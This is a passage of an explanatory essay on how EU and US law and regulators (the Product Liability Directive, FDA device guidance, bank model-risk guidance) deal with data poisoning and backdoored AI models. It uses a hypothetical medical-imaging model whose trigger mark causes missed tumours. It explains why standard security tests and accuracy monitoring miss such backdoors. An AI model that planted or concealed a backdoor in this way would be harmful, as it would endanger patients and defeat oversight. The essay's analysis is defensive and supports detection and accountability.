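18 / 10,018 ≈ 0.2%

Now suppose an expert finds the trigger and sees the mark on her scan. The backdoor misreads 18 of the 20 marked scans a year. At the model's usual error rate of 5%, it would misread only about 0.1 of the other two, so the chance becomes

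18 / 18.1 ≈ 99%

The Directive has two provisions that could help her get from the first figure to the second. One is a duty to disclose evidence, which Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists among the main changes. If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the vendor to hand over relevant evidence. If the vendor refuses, the court must presume a defect unless the vendor proves otherwise. The most useful evidence would be the model itself, the list of its data sources and the results of any scans for backdoors. But the vendor has to disclose only what it has, so a vendor that kept no records of its training data might be in a better position than one whose careful records show a problem.

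The other provision concerns complex products, including AI. According to Mondaq's *Navigating the Evolving Product Liability Landscape*, a court may presume the defect, the causal link or both if they are sufficiently likely and the claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove her case. A probability of 0.2% is unlikely to be enough, so she would probably still need an expert to find the trigger.

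The vendor may also have the development risk defence, which lets a manufacturer escape liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough to detect the defect when the product went on the market. The vendor could point to the many published detectors that fail against some kinds of poison. The patient could reply that the defence depends on whether anyone knew how to find this defect, and that the lack of an agreed test doesn't show that nobody did. Her expert could test the public collection with detectors published before the sale and see whether any picked out the 300 scans. The vendor would object that the expert already knew what to look for and could choose the tool and settings most likely to find it.

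Mondaq notes that it is unclear how this defence will interact with the presumption for complex products. According to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), member states may also decide whether to allow the defence, and their draft laws already differ on this and on how much evidence the parties must disclose. Two patients harmed by the same backdoor could therefore get different legal outcomes in different countries.

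### Medical devices in the US

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices that attackers could use data poisoning to affect diagnoses by "deliberately injecting inauthentic or maliciously modified data". It suggests that makers consider cleaning and authenticating their data, looking for anomalies, checking hashes and using adversarial training. But adversarial training is mainly a defence against altered inputs, and TrojAI's results suggest it may make backdoor detectors more likely to flag a clean model.

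The draft sets two minimum security tests. Penetration testing means trying to break into the system, and fuzz testing means feeding it malformed inputs to see whether it fails. Neither is designed to find a backdoor. A scan with a small trigger mark in the corner is a valid input, and the model responds to it without crashing.

Other parts of the draft would be more useful in this case. The FDA asks makers who build on a pre-trained model to specify the dataset used to train it and how they obtained the model. The vendor would have had to name the public collection. If someone later reported the 300 scans, the FDA could look up which devices were affected.

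The FDA also recommends testing on data from sites not used in development and reporting results separately for each type of imaging equipment. If the mark comes from one type of scanner, ten scans from that scanner would produce about nine errors, instead of the fewer than one expected at an ordinary error rate. The separate results for that scanner would reveal the problem, which the overall accuracy figure would hide. This method fails if the test sites don't use that scanner, or if the attacker adds the mark by hand to chosen patients' scans.

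The guidance isn't binding and was still a draft on 22 October 2026, according to Blue Goat Cyber, a medical-device security company. It seems to influence reviews anyway. *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports a "dramatic increase" in the FDA's security questions about AI devices, including questions about poisoning. The FDA has also recognised CR515:2025, an industry report on the security of devices that use machine learning. A maker that ignored poisoning could therefore face difficult questions, even though no rule defines a good answer.

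### Banks in the US

On 17 April 2026 three US bank regulators replaced their guidance on managing the risks of models, such as those that score borrowers. The new text, in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, never mentions poisoning but does cover models from outside suppliers. Under the guidance, a bank should try to understand the data used to develop a supplier's model and keep comparing the model's answers with actual outcomes, even if the supplier keeps its code and data secret.

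*Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, describes guidance meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are changing so quickly. Supervisors won't criticize a bank solely for not following it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe or unsound practices.

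The OCC has listed data poisoning elsewhere among the challenges of more advanced AI, along with "validation challenges where industry approaches are evolving", in a report quoted in Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). The OCC also accepted in that report that banks might expand their use of generative AI and agents for material financial decisions.

In November 2026 the OCC published a framework for the examiners who inspect banks' use of AI, which the US government now officially calls "super intelligence". The framework creates no enforceable requirements, but it includes data and model integrity among the security controls a bank might use, and suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).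 Backdoors cause this kind of rare event. An examiner could use the framework to ask a bank how it would notice one, but would have no agreed standard for judging the answer.

### What deployers can do now

A hospital or bank that uses a model can reduce its risk without waiting for a standard, although the evidence for most available measures is indirect.

A buyer can ask suppliers for provenance records and, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners suggest, for test results showing how well the suppliers' filters work. Provenance records help mainly after someone has discovered poison and the developer needs to remove a bad source completely. No known study has measured whether buyers who demand records end up with fewer poisoned models.

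Testing on the deployer's own data has better support, at least against poison without a trigger, such as the bad medical advice in Yang, Jin and colleagues' experiments. Finding a backdoor is harder, but the hospital could follow up the patients whose scans the model had cleared, count the missed tumours and sort them by scanner. This might reveal a trigger linked to one machine.

Watching for a change in accuracy is much less useful. According to the agencies' guide, slow changes in a model's performance are more likely to come from data drift, and abrupt, dramatic ones from an attack. But a backdoor that was there from the start doesn't cause either kind of change.

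Deployers that keep old versions of a model can return to one from before the poisoning, if they have one, and the old versions also serve as evidence. The FDA recommends that makers record which version of a device they used for each patient in a study. If hospitals did the same in everyday care, an expert could later run a patient's scan through the exact model that misread it.

Abtahi and colleagues propose cross-checking with an independent system, which can catch targeted errors even if no one knows the trigger. A second model that is 95% accurate and doesn't contain the backdoor should disagree with the first on about 17 of the 18 backdoor errors, but doctors would have to find them among roughly 19,000 disagreements a year. Levine and Feizi's proof supports the basic idea only if the two models learned from separate data, which a hospital can't confirm without records of where the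 data came from.

Limits on automatic action are the easiest to justify, because they reduce the damage whether or not anyone detects the poison. If a bank's AI agent can approve up to 50 payments a day without human review, each no larger than $1,000, a backdoor can cost the bank at most $50,000 a day in unreviewed payments. The OCC (2026) suggests basing controls on the consequences of failure rather than on how advanced the system is. By that measure, a simple program that can move money may need tighter limits than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. A daily limit is harder to apply to diagnosis, where a single missed tumour can be fatal, so a hospital would have to require a doctor's reading before closing a case.

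### Are general duties of care enough?

One view is that the law doesn't need a special test for poisoning. Companies already have to take reasonable care, and courts can use expert evidence to decide what was reasonable. US bank regulators similarly set no detailed requirements but can act against unsafe practices. This lets the expected level of care rise as research improves, whereas a written test could fall behind.

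Official advice on poisoning has already fallen behind the research. In May 2025 the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommended adding more clean training data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples so that the model "forgets" them. Later that year, Souly and colleagues' 250-document result suggested that this does little against backdoors. If the earlier advice had become a fixed rule, developers would still have received credit for following it. Under a general duty of care, a court could instead ask whether a developer should have known about the newer research.

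The objection to general duties is that they leave the injured person to prove a hidden cause. In an ordinary negligence case, the patient usually has to show that the vendor was careless and that this probably caused her injury. She starts with a 0.2% chance that a backdoor was involved, no access to the model and perhaps no reason to suspect poisoning. Most such patients would never bring a claim, so the threat of lawsuits gives the vendor little reason to look for backdoors. The new Directive removes the need to prove carelessness, but its disclosure rules only help people who can already present a plausible case, which a patient who doesn't suspect the model can't do.

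The objection is stronger, but an agreed test would only partly answer it. A vendor could still have sold a model that passed the test but had a backdoor, and the patient would still need to find the trigger. It would help her more directly if companies had to keep each version of a model, log which version handled each case and preserve the list of training sources. Lawmakers could require this now, because none of it depends on researchers agreeing how to detect poison.
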